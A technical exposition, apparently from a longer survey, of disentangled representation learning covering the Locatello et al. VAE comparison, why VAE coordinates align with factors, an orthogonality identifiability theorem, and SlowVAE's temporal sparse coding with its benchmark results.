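By 2019 several such methods had shown favourable results, and Locatello and colleagues compared them under equal conditions. They trained β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, both versions of DIP-VAE, and AnnealedVAE, which gradually relaxes the limit on the code's information during training. They trained each method on seven datasets with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 models. All models had the same convolutional architecture and optimiser, and ten latent coordinates.

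Stronger penalties generally reduced the total correlation between the noisy samples, but the total correlation between the means generally rose, except with DIP-VAE-I, which acts on the means directly. Noise can account for such a gap. Suppose two means each have variance 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9. Adding independent noise with variance 0.9 to each lowers the correlation between the samples to 0.09, but the means, which serve as the representation, remain as dependent as before.

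The choice of method mattered less than the papers proposing the methods had suggested. On average, the objective function explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and the objective and penalty strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. Runs with a good seed and a poor penalty strength often scored higher than runs with a bad seed and a good penalty strength.

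Variation between seeds matters because researchers can't recognise the good runs. Disentanglement scores require the true factors, which are unknown wherever unsupervised disentanglement would be useful. Locatello and colleagues tested substitutes that need no labels, including reconstruction error, the KL term and total correlation, and found no clear relation to the disentanglement scores. They also tried choosing the method's settings on a dataset with known factors and transferring them. The table shows how often the chosen settings, always run with a new seed, did at least as well as a randomly selected model.

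| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

The right-hand column shows the situation of someone with a new, unlabelled dataset. When both the dataset and the score changed, careful selection was hardly better than chance.

Locatello and colleagues also tested a common argument for disentanglement, that a readout should need fewer labelled examples. They trained readouts to predict the true factors from the representation, and measured efficiency as accuracy with 100 examples divided by accuracy with 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably go with higher efficiency. They advise caution because their models did not reliably disentangle the factors, and the result might change with models that do. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that these methods did not reliably recover the factors, but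 much weaker evidence about what a readout could do with well-separated factors, and it did not test shortcuts.

### Why the coordinates sometimes line up with the factors

The best seeds scored higher than we would expect if the latent coordinates were at a random angle to the factors. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) traced this alignment to the encoder's noise.

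If all of a trained VAE's codes are rotated and the decoder undoes the rotation before producing the image, the reconstructions stay the same. The prior is rotationally symmetric, so the objective in its general form does not change either. But an actual VAE cannot always make this change, because its encoder outputs a separate standard deviation σ for each coordinate and no correlations between them. Its noise therefore forms an ellipse whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. Rotating the code can tilt the ellipse, which this encoder cannot represent. Designers chose the restriction mainly because it makes the calculations easy, which is why "Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)" includes the words "by accident".

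Rolínek and colleagues show the effect with a decoder that turns two coordinates into three pixel values:

(x, y) → (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y).

Noise with standard deviations σₓ and σ_y in x and y causes an expected squared error of 50σₓ² + 3σ_y², since 4² + 3² + 5² = 50 and 1² + 1² + 1² = 3. For precise coordinates, the KL term depends on the noise almost only through log σₓ + log σ_y, so a given KL value fixes the product σₓσ_y, say at k. The error is lowest, at 2√(50·3)·k ≈ 24.5k, when x has less noise than y, because x affects the reconstruction more. Rotating the code by 45 degrees leaves the noise-free reconstructions unchanged, but it changes the coefficients to 30.5 and 22.5 and more than doubles the lowest possible error, to 52.4k.

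In general, the lowest error depends on the product of the lengths of the decoder's columns, where each column lists how much every pixel changes per unit of one coordinate. Rotating the coordinates makes this product smallest when the columns are orthogonal, meaning that the pixel-by-pixel products of any two columns sum to zero. In the example, the minimum over all rotations is 23.2k. For a nonlinear decoder, the same reasoning applies near each image, with the columns given by the local slopes. The noise therefore favours decoders whose coordinates change the image in locally orthogonal directions. This resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by orthogonal directions of greatest variance.

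Position and size can satisfy this condition. When a white square with slightly blurred edges moves right, pixels brighten along its right edge and darken along its left edge. When it grows around its centre, pixels brighten along both edges. The products of these two sets of changes cancel across the two edges, so the directions are orthogonal. The rotated coordinates u₁ and u₂ from the previous section have orthogonal effects only if a unit of position and a unit of size change the image by the same amount. In that case every rotation preserves orthogonality, and the noise does not favour one rotation over another near that image.

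Two experiments removed the restriction on the noise. Rolínek and colleagues let the encoder of a β-VAE output a full covariance matrix, so the noise could form a tilted ellipse. On dSprites, the model's score on a variant of the MIG fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder. The decoder's columns also moved further from orthogonality. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, replaced the encoder's simple noise with a more flexible distribution and left the rest of the β-VAE unchanged. DCI disentanglement fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D. A more flexible encoder can match the independent prior more closely, so if independence were the main cause of disentanglement, the scores should have risen.

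Simon and colleagues also argue from *normalizing flows*, invertible networks that compute the exact probability of each data point. With an independent prior, a flow's training objective contains the same total correlation term as a VAE's, yet standard flows don't disentangle. This contradicts the view of Chen and colleagues that total correlation explains the success of β-VAE. Penalising total correlation may still help, since β-TCVAE had higher average scores than β-VAE in these tests too, but orthogonality seems to be necessary as well.

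In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) changed the images instead of the network. They reasoned that if VAEs depend on the local directions in which images vary, small changes to the pixels should be able to mislead them. They took one entangled and one disentangled model from repeated runs of a β-VAE, then trained a network to add a faint pattern to each image that made the image easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled one. The patterns depended only on the true factors, which stayed the same.

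On the altered Shapes3D images, the average MIG of β-VAE fell from 0.60 to 0.09, and that of β-TCVAE from 0.58 to 0.24. Random noise of the same strength did not lower their scores (0.66 and 0.60). SlowVAE, which also learns from changes between video frames, fell from 0.53 to 0.13. Permutation-contrastive learning, which uses temporal information but is not a VAE, stayed about the same, at 0.44 before and 0.47 after. The standard image sets thus happened to suit VAEs, and a barely visible change removed that advantage.

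### From an accident to a theorem

Simon and colleagues treat orthogonality as an explicit assumption about how images are generated, rather than as a side effect of the noise. Under two main assumptions, they prove that the factors are identifiable up to reordering and a separate invertible transformation of each one.

**Orthogonal effects.** At every setting of the factors, changing one factor alters the observation in a direction orthogonal to the effect of changing any other. In symbols, for the generator g,

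(∂g/∂zᵢ) · (∂g/∂zⱼ) = 0 for all i ≠ j.

Each factor has a bounded range, and any value of one can occur with any values of the others. Some combinations may be much rarer than others, so the factors can be strongly dependent.

Orthogonality alone would leave too many explanations. For example, the observed position of a ball on a rectangular field can be described by its distances along the two sides, or by its distance and direction from the centre. Both descriptions have orthogonal effects, because moving the ball outwards is at right angles to moving it around the centre. However, the ball can be at the greatest distance from the centre only in the directions of the corners, so not every distance can be combined with every direction. Only the distances along the sides allow every combination, so they are the factors.

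The proof compares two explanations of the same data that both satisfy the assumptions. Let h be the function that turns the factors of one into the factors of the other.

1. Because both generators have orthogonal effects, h can do only three things near any point: stretch each coordinate, rotate or reflect, and stretch each coordinate again.
2. Because all combinations are possible, each set of factors fills a box, which stretching the coordinates turns into a cube. So h maps a cube onto a cube. It is smooth and invertible up to the boundary, so it takes corners to corners and edges to edges.
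3. Only one factor varies along an edge. For h to map edges to edges, its rotation there can do no more than reorder the coordinates and flip their signs.
4. A further condition extends this from the corners to the interior, where h therefore cannot mix the factors either.

The condition in step 4 is less intuitive than the two main assumptions. It requires that if varying the factors one at a time leaves the rotation between two explanations unchanged, to any order of derivative, then varying them together also leaves it unchanged. Simon and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that an effect appearing only under joint variation would belong to no single factor. But it restricts pairs of generators, so it is hard to see how anyone would check it for a real dataset. The proof also requires the generators to be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness in which a function's behaviour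 near one point determines it everywhere.

A companion result covers independent factors, whose ranges may be unbounded if the generator behaves regularly at the extremes. As in linear ICA, at most one factor may be Gaussian, because rotating two Gaussian factors can preserve both their distribution and the orthogonality of their effects.

### Why the two theorems are compatible

Simon and colleagues say their findings challenge the impossibility result, but the two theorems concern different sets of generators. Locatello and colleagues allowed any generator, so for every entangled set of factors f(z), some generator produced the same images. Requiring the factors to have orthogonal effects on the images rules out most of these alternatives.

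In the earlier example with two uniform factors, the simplest generator outputs the pair (z₁, z₂) itself as the observation. Changes in z₁ and z₂ then move the observation in perpendicular directions, as the assumption requires. The rival factors from that example are just as independent and give the same distribution of observations. But at the observation (0.9, 0.5), changes in the two rival factors move the observation in directions about 132.5 degrees apart, so the rival factors violate the assumption.

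The assumption of orthogonal effects excludes the rival, but nothing in the images shows that the rival is false. If the true generator lacked such effects, a method built on this assumption could return the wrong factors. The new theorem's assumption is therefore an inductive bias of the kind that Locatello and colleagues said was necessary, and the method is unsupervised only in the sense that it needs no labels.

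### Tests of the theorem

Simon and colleagues tested the theorem with normalizing flows on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. The generators had orthogonal effects by construction, and the factors were either independent or strongly dependent with all combinations possible. Half of the 720 flows had an additional penalty,

Σᵢ log ‖column i‖ − log |det J|,

where J is the matrix of the generator's slopes and det J its determinant. The penalty compares the product of the columns' lengths with the volume of the box they span, and is zero only when they are orthogonal. The noise in a VAE has the same effect indirectly.

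All the flows fitted the data about equally well, but only those with the penalty came close to recovering the factors. The table shows the average results for six independent factors, with VAEs for comparison. The MCC here uses rank correlation and has a maximum of 1 instead of 100.

| Model | MCC | DCI disentanglement | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow without penalty | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| VAE | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
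| β-TCVAE | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Flow with orthogonality penalty | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.61 |

Results were similar when the factors were dependent. This matters for shortcuts because a penalty on total correlation works against any representation that keeps dependent factors separate. Recovery was worse with nine factors. Simon and colleagues attribute this to training, which sometimes folded the space of factors onto itself and then could not undo the fold. To prevent this, they added another penalty that uses some prior knowledge of the factors' range. The experiments confirm that a network can find the factors when the assumptions hold, but the data were designed to satisfy those assumptions, so the experiments are no evidence that photographs satisfy them.

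### Do real images meet the assumptions?

Simon and colleagues define factors as orthogonal rather than verifying orthogonality in each dataset. The factors identified using the theorem may therefore differ from the ones a person has in mind. For example, a white rectangle can be described by its centre and width, or by its left edge and width. With the centre fixed, widening the rectangle brightens pixels on both sides, and this effect is orthogonal to that of moving it. With the left edge fixed, widening brightens pixels only on the right side, which moving the rectangle to the right also brightens, so the effects are not orthogonal. Both descriptions are sensible, but only the first satisfies the assumption.

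In photographs, the most promising factors to disentangle are those that affect different regions. An animal and the ground around it mostly occupy separate pixels, so changes to one are nearly orthogonal to changes to the other. Lighting and the orientation of an object are harder to separate because both alter the shading of the same surface, and there is no general reason for those changes to be orthogonal. Simon and colleagues point out that other researchers have used orthogonality penalties successfully in image generation. However, Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real data reliably has the local structure that VAEs exploit, and their altered images show that small alterations can disturb it.

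No one has yet tested the flow method on photographs. It computes the full matrix of derivatives at every training step, which Simon and colleagues call computationally prohibitive for images. They consider enforcing orthogonality with less computation an open problem.

The assumption that all combinations are possible is the greater obstacle to applying the theorem to shortcuts. The theorem covers continuous factors, such as the size of a cow and the amount of grass around it. If large cows usually stand on a lot of grass but sometimes on bare sand, the assumption can still hold, although a finite dataset may contain too few exceptions to learn from. If the amount of grass always rises with the size of the cow, some combinations never occur, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the two factors can be separated.

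## How temporal sparse coding uses rare large changes to single out the factors

Most of the methods described so far learn from separate images. A video also shows the order of the images. From one frame to the next, most of an object's factors usually barely change, and occasionally one changes a lot. Klindt and colleagues call such transitions sparse. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a model that reproduces the distribution of neighbouring frames must recover the true factors, up to order and sign. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns images drawn independently of one another.

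### Sparse codes and slow features

Temporal sparse coding combines two older ideas from research on vision. One is *sparse coding*, which describes a small piece of an image as a weighted sum of patterns, chosen so that most of the weights are close to zero. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) used it to account for simple cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, which respond to structure of a particular place, orientation and scale. In that work the values themselves are sparse, which doesn't suit a factor such as the position of a square, because the position isn't usually zero, though it may well stay the same most of the time.

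The other idea, slowness, is that slowly varying quantities are good candidates for the factors behind the pixels. When someone in a striped shirt walks past a camera, individual pixels flicker between light and dark, while the person's position changes gradually. Wiskott (2003) traces this principle to a 1989 article by Geoffrey Hinton and to several papers from the early 1990s. Hyvärinen, in *Activity bubbles and natural image sequences*, notes that maximising either sparseness or coherence over time produces the properties of simple cells, so the two ideas had already been connected.

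The best-known method based on slowness is *slow feature analysis* (SFA), introduced by Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002). It looks for functions of the input whose outputs y₁, y₂ and so on change as little as possible, measured by the average of (yᵢ′ − yᵢ)², where yᵢ′ is the output at the next moment. Each output must have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise a constant output would be optimal. The outputs must also be uncorrelated, or all of them could be copies of the slowest one.

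*Slow Feature Analysis (SFA)*, a page by the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, describes the algorithm in three steps:

1. Expand the input with nonlinear terms. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ become five: x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂².
2. Shift, rescale and decorrelate the result, so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction.
3. Compute the differences between neighbouring moments, and choose the directions in which these differences vary least.

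After step 2, any set of perpendicular directions meets the conditions on the outputs, so SFA can choose between them only by slowness. Suppose an algorithm has recovered position and size up to a rotation, and that their mean squared changes are 0.02 and 0.08. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two mixtures, each with a mean squared change of 0.05. SFA looks for the slowest single output first, so it finds position. If position and size both had a mean squared change of 0.05, all rotations would be equally slow and SFA could not separate the two.

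The sum of the two mean squared changes is 0.10 at every angle, whether or not the speeds differ, so a method that minimises only this sum never separates the factors. Schüler and Wiskott (2025), in *Slow Feature Analysis as Variational Inference Objective*, show that one kind of VAE is such a method. They assume that each latent vector equals the previous one plus standard normal noise, and they fix the standard deviation of the encoder's noise at 1. The VAE's KL term then equals, up to a constant, half the sum of the squared changes in the encoder's means.

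In this model, reconstruction takes the place of SFA's conditions. Shrinking all the codes would make them change more slowly, but because the noise has a fixed size, the codes of different images would overlap and the decoder could not tell the images apart. However, reconstruction does not determine the angle of the codes, because a decoder can undo a rotation.

### A jump before and after a rotation

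Suppose a square jumps one unit to the right and keeps its size, so the change in (position, size) is (1, 0). In the coordinates u₁ and u₂ from the earlier example, which are position and size rotated by 45 degrees, the same jump is (0.71, 0.71). The sum of squared changes is 1 in both cases, but the sum of absolute changes is 1 for the true factors and 1.41 for the rotated ones. A penalty on absolute changes therefore favours the true factors for this pair of frames.

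For other pairs, the penalty favours the wrong coordinates. If the square moves right by 0.71 and also grows by 0.71, the change in the rotated coordinates is (0, 1), which has a smaller sum of absolute changes. The penalty therefore works only if jumps in a single factor are common enough compared with joint changes like this one, which depends on how things move in actual videos.

### How objects change in real videos

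Klindt and colleagues measured this in two collections of videos in which annotators had outlined the objects. YouTube-VOS contains a wide range of objects, with outlines a sixth of a second apart. KITTI-MOTS contains pedestrians in street scenes, with neighbouring frames about 0.05 seconds apart on average. They computed the area of each outline and the horizontal and vertical position of its centre, then recorded how these changed between neighbouring outlines. The two collections gave more than 300,000 transitions.

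They fitted the changes with a *generalised Laplace distribution*, whose density is proportional to

exp(−λ|Δ|^α),

where Δ is the change. The rate λ sets the typical size of the changes. The shape α is 2 for a normal distribution and 1 for an ordinary Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails. Smaller values make the peak sharper and the tails heavier still. The fitted shapes were all well below 1:

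| Fitted α | Area | Horizontal position | Vertical position |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube-VOS (234,652 transitions) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| KITTI-MOTS (82,506 transitions) | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

A generalised Laplace distribution with a small α describes objects that mostly stay put but occasionally move a long way. With α = 0.5, about 28% of changes are smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, compared with 8% for a normal distribution, and 2.2% are larger than three standard deviations, compared with 0.3%.

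The fit is much better than a normal distribution's. Such comparisons are usually made in *nats*, where one nat is a difference of 1 in the natural logarithm of the probability. For horizontal position in YouTube-VOS, the reported likelihoods imply that a Laplace distribution improves on a normal one by 0.38 nats per transition, and that fitting α adds another 0.10. Replacing the normal distribution therefore matters more than choosing between α = 1 and α = 0.5.

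Sparsity should fade as the gap between frames grows, because the sum of many independent changes approaches a normal distribution. On the pedestrian outlines, Klindt and colleagues also paired frames that were further apart, and α stayed below 1 for every gap they tried.

However, each of these histograms describes only one factor, which is not enough to fix the axes. Suppose that each object has its own speed, which scales its changes in both position and size, and that for a given speed these changes are independent and normal. If the squared speeds follow an exponential distribution, the changes in each factor, pooled over all objects, follow a Laplace distribution. But the joint distribution of the two changes is round, so rotating it makes no difference. Sparse changes single out the axes only if the factors tend to jump at different times.

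Real factors partly violate the assumption that they change independently. Klindt and colleagues found that changes in position and area depend on each other, as one would expect when a person walks towards the camera. They also point out that they measured flat projections of objects, and that movement in three dimensions may have different statistics. The measurements don't include orientation, which is hard to estimate from an outline, or lighting and colour, which an outline doesn't show. They are good evidence that position and apparent size change sparsely, but weaker evidence that the large changes in each occur independently.

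### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns pairs of neighbouring frames, x = g(z) and x′ = g(z′). It compares the true model with a learned one, and has these conditions:

- Both generators are *injective*, meaning that two different settings of the factors never produce the same image. They are also defined for all factor values and differentiable almost everywhere.
- In the first frame, the factors are independent standard normal variables.
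- Each factor changes independently of the others, with a density proportional to exp(−λ|z′ᵢ − zᵢ|^α). All factors share the same λ and the same α, and α is less than 2.
- The learned model has the correct values of λ and α.
- The learned model produces exactly the same distribution of image pairs as the true one.

The learned generator must then equal the true one, except that the factors may be reordered and some of their signs flipped. This result is stronger than the theorem on orthogonal effects, which also allows each factor to be stretched. Here the model prevents stretching by fixing the distribution of each factor in the first frame.

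The stronger conclusion requires detailed knowledge of the factors. An object's position within a picture is bounded, so its distribution can't be exactly normal. The measured distributions have different shapes for area and position, so no single α is right for all three factors. Injectivity fails when one object hides another, or when a square looks the same after a quarter turn. The last condition also requires unlimited data and perfect training. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that several of the assumptions don't hold in practice, and say that the effects need further study.

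### Why only order and sign remain open

The proof is about whether a function h can turn the true factors into an alternative set of factors and still satisfy all the conditions. The impossibility theorem shows that infinitely many such functions exist for single images. On pairs of frames, these functions violate the conditions, because a large change in one true factor would cause large changes in all the alternative factors at once.

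The argument runs as follows.

1. Since the generators are injective, two models with the same distribution of image pairs also have the same distribution of factor pairs. So the pair h(z), h(z′) must follow the same model as z, z′.

2. For the first frame alone, this means that h preserves the standard normal distribution. Rotations do so, and so do the functions constructed in the impossibility theorem when the factors are normal.

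3. For both frames together, write D(z, z′) for the sum of |z′ᵢ − zᵢ|^α over all factors, and ‖z‖² for the sum of the squared factors. Equating the two densities and taking logarithms gives

   λ[D(z, z′) − D(h(z), h(z′))] = ½[‖z′‖² − ‖h(z′)‖²].

4. Now choose two identical frames, z = z′. Nothing changes between them, so both D terms are zero. The right-hand side must then be zero as well, which means that h preserves the length of every vector z′.

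5. The right-hand side is therefore zero for every pair of frames, not just identical ones. So D(z, z′) always equals D(h(z), h(z′)), and h preserves this distance between any two points.

6. By the Mazur–Ulam theorem, an invertible map that preserves distances of this kind is linear apart from a shift. Since h also preserves lengths, there is no shift, and h is a rotation or reflection.

7. Finally, let a single factor change by 1. The map h turns this into some change v in the rival factors. Because h preserves lengths, the squares of the entries of v add up to 1. Because it preserves D, the values |vᵢ|^α also add up to 1. But when α is less than 2, any number strictly between 0 and 1 has |vᵢ|^α > vᵢ². Both sums can equal 1 only if v has a single nonzero entry, which is 1 or −1.

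Each true factor thus corresponds to one rival factor, possibly with its sign flipped. A rotation by 45 degrees fails at step 7 because the squares of (0.71, 0.71) add up to 1, but the absolute values add up to 1.41. With α = 2, both sums are sums of squares, so every rotation passes. The factors therefore can't be identified from normally distributed changes with equal rates, even with unlimited video.

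Step 6 has a gap when α is below 1, as it is in real videos, because the Mazur–Ulam theorem applies to norms and D then doesn't come from one. The conclusion still holds, but it needs a longer argument. At almost every point, the derivative of h can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. Because h is continuous, switching from one such arrangement to another would make it fold, and it would no longer be invertible.

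### How much evidence one pair provides

The theorem shows that the true factors fit best, but not by how much. Suppose that the changes Δ₁ and Δ₂ are independent and follow a Laplace distribution with rate λ, and that the model assumes this. Ignoring a constant, the model's loss for a pair of frames is λ(|Δ₁| + |Δ₂|). Both λ|Δ₁| and λ|Δ₂| average 1, so the expected loss is 2.

In the rotated coordinates, the changes are (Δ₁ − Δ₂)/√2 and (Δ₁ + Δ₂)/√2. The averages of |Δ₁ − Δ₂| and |Δ₁ + Δ₂| are both 1.5/λ. Dividing by √2 and multiplying by λ gives an average penalty of 1.06 for each coordinate, or 2.12 in total. The true factors are therefore preferred by only about 0.12 nats per pair. This is much less than for the jump of (1, 0), because both factors change in many pairs, and some of those pairs favour the rotated coordinates.

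Evidence from independent pairs adds up, so 100 pairs give about 12 nats on average, or odds of roughly 185,000 to 1 in favour of the true factors. Successive frames of one video are not independent, so in practice it would take more pairs to reach those odds. Other terms in the training objective can also outweigh this preference. The reconstruction error of a 64-by-64 image, for example, is a sum over 4,096 pixels. If a wrong angle made the images slightly easier to reconstruct, the reduction in error could exceed the tenth of a nat per pair that favours the true factors.

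The same calculation works for changes with α = 0.5, which is close to the value in the videos. The table gives the expected loss per pair for two independent factors, with each model's rate set to best fit the data.

| Changes in the data | Model's assumption | Cost with true factors | Cost after 45-degree rotation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace (α = 1) | Laplace | 2.00 | 2.12 | 0.12 |
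| α = 0.5 | Laplace | 2.00 | 2.30 | 0.30 |
| α = 0.5 | α = 0.5 | 4.00 | 4.52 | 0.52 |
| Either | Normal (α = 2) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The values in different rows leave out different constants, so only the differences within each row can be compared across rows. Sparser changes provide more evidence per pair. A Laplace model gets some of this benefit even though its shape is wrong for the data, a case the theorem doesn't cover. In this example, at least, having the model's α below 2 matters more than having it exactly right. The figures also depend on the factors jumping independently. If a shared speed makes the joint distribution rotationally symmetric, the difference is zero in every row.

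### The SlowVAE objective

To apply the theorem to images, Klindt and colleagues built SlowVAE, a variational autoencoder for pairs of frames. It encodes each frame separately. For frame x, the encoder outputs a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each latent coordinate, and for the next frame x′ it outputs μᵢ′ and σᵢ′. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z) + log p(x′|z′)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − γ·E[KL(q(z′|x′) ‖ p(z′|z))].

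The first two parts are an ordinary VAE's reconstruction term, applied to both frames, and its penalty on the code, applied only to the first frame. Neither depends on how the frames are related.

The last term contains the new assumption. It compares the code of the second frame with a Laplace distribution centred on the code of the first:

p(z′|z) = Πᵢ (λ/2)·exp(−λ|zᵢ′ − zᵢ|).

The encoder's distribution is normal and the prior is Laplace, but their KL divergence still has an exact formula. Write m for the difference μᵢ′ − zᵢ, and σ for σᵢ′. As before, Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For one coordinate, the divergence is

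λ[σ√(2/π)·exp(−m²/(2σ²)) + m(2Φ(m/σ) − 1)] − log(λ/2) − log(σ√(2πe)).

The expression in square brackets is the absolute change averaged over the encoder's noise. When the noise is small compared with the change, this expression is almost exactly |m|. The term −log(λ/2) is a constant that comes from the height of the Laplace distribution. The last term rises as σ shrinks, so the loss penalizes very precise codes, as in an ordinary VAE.

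With λ = 6 and σ = 0.1, a coordinate that doesn't change has a penalty of 0.26, and one that changes by 1 has a penalty of 5.79. A jump of (1, 0) in the true factors therefore has a total penalty of 6.05. After a 45-degree rotation, both coordinates change by 0.71, for a penalty of 4.03 each and 8.06 in total. The total is 2.01 lower for the true factors, a slightly smaller difference than the 2.49 there would be without noise.

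For small changes the noise matters much more. When m is well below σ, the bracket is approximately

σ√(2/π)·(1 + m²/(2σ²)),

which grows with the square of the change. If σ is the same for all coordinates, the penalty then treats all rotations almost alike, as the squared cost does. So in SlowVAE, changes smaller than the encoder's noise say next to nothing about the axes, and most of the information comes from the larger jumps.

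The objective is defined as an average over random samples of zᵢ, the code of the first frame. Klindt and colleagues instead used the encoder's mean μᵢ as a single sample and found that this worked well. They also trained on each pair of frames in both orders, which gives more training signal from the same batch of images.

### Choosing α, λ and γ

SlowVAE uses α = 1, the Laplace distribution, although the measured values are closer to 0.5. Klindt and colleagues chose this distribution because it is simple, well understood, and leads to the exact formula above. They argue that any α below 2 breaks the symmetry between rotations, and the second row of the table agrees with this for α = 0.5.

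They tried random values for the other two settings, with γ between 1 and 16 and λ between 1 and 10. They compared the resulting models using unsupervised disentanglement ranking, a score that does not require the true factors. Values near γ = 10 and λ = 6 scored best on most datasets, so they used these in all their experiments. Using the same values throughout matters because Locatello and colleagues had found that values tuned on one dataset transferred poorly to others.

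With λ = 6, the assumed average absolute change in a factor between frames is 1/6, or about 0.17, of its standard deviation. The theorem requires this rate to be exactly right, but the correct rate depends on how fast things move and how far apart the frames are, so λ = 6 cannot be exactly right for every dataset.

The weight γ works like β in a β-VAE. With γ = 10, the advantage of 2.01 in the example becomes about 20, so small differences in reconstruction are less likely to override it. But the objective is a lower bound on the log-probability of the data only if γ is at most 1. At γ = 10, training no longer simply fits the theorem's model to the data, and it may give up some reconstruction accuracy for codes that change less. The theorem motivates SlowVAE but does not guarantee that the trained network finds the factors.

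Klindt and colleagues demonstrate one way the method can fail. They generated two factors whose changes followed a Laplace distribution and used a very simple observation, (z₁, κz₂), with κ between 0.1 and 1. When κ was below 0.4, the encoder stopped representing z₂ and output only noise for it, because encoding z₂ improved the reconstruction too little to offset its KL penalty. The loss kept improving during training even though recovery of the factors got worse.

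SlowFlow, a normalizing flow with the same assumptions about changes, has no encoder noise and recovered both factors consistently. However, flows normally need as many latent coordinates as pixels, which makes them hard to use on images. In another test, with nonlinear generators and 20 latent coordinates, SlowVAE recovered the factors increasingly well as the observations grew from 20 to 2,000 dimensions. The higher-dimensional observations are more like images, where many pixels depend on each factor.

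SlowVAE's encoder has the same restricted noise as an ordinary VAE's, so SlowVAE is also biased towards coordinates with orthogonal effects on the image. When it separates the factors, the sparse prior may therefore not be the only reason. A fair test of the prior would compare SlowVAE with an otherwise identical model that assumes normally distributed changes.

### Other penalties on change

Researchers had used absolute penalties on change before SlowVAE, in deep networks trained partly with labels, and one group that used a squared penalty reported that an absolute one performed similarly on its task. *Autoencoding Slow Representations for Semi-supervised Data Efficient Regression* (Struckmeier, Tiwari and Kyrki, 2020) compared an absolute penalty, a squared penalty, the SlowVAE term and a new term. The representations were judged by how well a second model could learn from them with few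 labels. The slow representations matched or outperformed those of a β-VAE, but none of the four penalties was best in every case.

This result is consistent with the theorem. A regression that uses all the coordinates can undo a rotation, so it may do equally well whether or not each coordinate follows one factor. The result suggests that slowness can help with later tasks for reasons other than disentanglement, and that a good score on such a task is poor evidence that a method has found the right axes.

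Struckmeier and colleagues' new term assumes that the latent coordinates follow Brownian motion, so the expected squared change grows in proportion to the time between two frames. SlowVAE applies the same λ to every pair of frames, however far apart they are. Brownian motion handles irregular gaps better, but its changes are normally distributed, so when all coordinates have equal rates, rotating them doesn't change the term.

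### Pairs in training, single images in use

SlowVAE learns from pairs of frames, but its encoder takes one image at a time. The second frame is used only in the training objective, whose last term compares the two codes. After training, a user can give the encoder a single photograph and take the means μᵢ as its latent coordinates, without using the decoder.

Slow feature analysis (SFA) works in the same way. Its outputs depend only on the current input, so it cannot make them slow by averaging over time, which would produce a slow signal whatever the input contained. An output can vary slowly only by responding to something in the scene that itself changes slowly.

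For a shortcut problem such as the cows on grass, an encoder could therefore learn from unlabelled videos of animals, and a readout could then learn from a separate set of labelled still photographs. The videos would have to show the relevant factors changing separately, for example a cow walking from grass onto a bare track.

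## What temporal sparse coding recovered in tests

Klindt and colleagues tested SlowVAE on pairs of images whose factors they knew or could measure. They used the same SlowVAE settings for all 13 image sets, counting variants separately, and trained every model with ten random seeds. They compared SlowVAE with two other methods that learn from pairs. Permutation-contrastive learning (PCL) trains an encoder to tell real neighbouring frames from shuffled ones, and Ada-GVAE is a VAE built on the assumption that the two images in a pair share some factors. PCL has no settings to tune. For Ada-GVAE, they chose the penalty strength separately for each image set, so SlowVAE had no advantage in tuning.

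### From artificial pairs to real outlines

The standard image sets contain only single images, so Klindt and colleagues had to choose how the second image of a pair would differ from the first. For dSprites, they made two versions. In the uniform version, one to four of the five factors jump to random new values and the others stay the same. In the Laplace version, each factor moves to a value near its old one, with probabilities that follow a Laplace distribution. Small moves are the most likely, but most factors change in most pairs.

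*Natural Sprites* shows simple shapes that move and change size by amounts measured in real videos. The measurements come from about 208,000 pairs of object outlines in neighbouring frames of YouTube-VOS. Shape, colour and orientation stay fixed within a pair. Shape is fixed because real objects rarely change shape category, and orientation because an outline does not reveal it reliably.

Each image in *KITTI Masks* is the silhouette of one real pedestrian, 64 by 64 pixels, with no street around it. The set has 84,626 frames in 2,120 sequences, and its three factors are the silhouette's horizontal position, vertical position and area. Paired frames are either adjacent, about 0.05 seconds apart on average, or up to five frames apart, averaging 0.15 seconds.

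The table gives the average MCC over the ten seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Image pairs | PCL | Ada-GVAE | SlowVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, uniform | 41.6 (1.5) | 46.0 (4.8) | 58.8 (8.9) |
| dSprites, Laplace | 67.9 (3.3) | 56.9 (4.2) | 69.8 (2.3) |
| Natural Sprites, continuous | 51.7 (3.0) | 48.4 (4.8) | 49.1 (4.0) |
| KITTI Masks, 0.05 s | 52.6 (5.1) | 62.6 (7.5) | 66.1 (4.5) |
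| KITTI Masks, 0.15 s | 58.5 (3.3) | 67.6 (6.7) | 79.6 (5.8) |

SlowVAE has the highest average in four rows, but its lead over the runner-up is statistically significant only on uniform dSprites and on KITTI Masks at 0.15 seconds.

Klindt and colleagues call the gain on uniform dSprites particularly surprising, because large random jumps contradict SlowVAE's assumption that small changes are the most common. A likely reason is that these pairs are sparse in another way, since on average half of the factors do not change, and in a quarter of the pairs only one does. A penalty on absolute changes favours the true factors in these single-change pairs.

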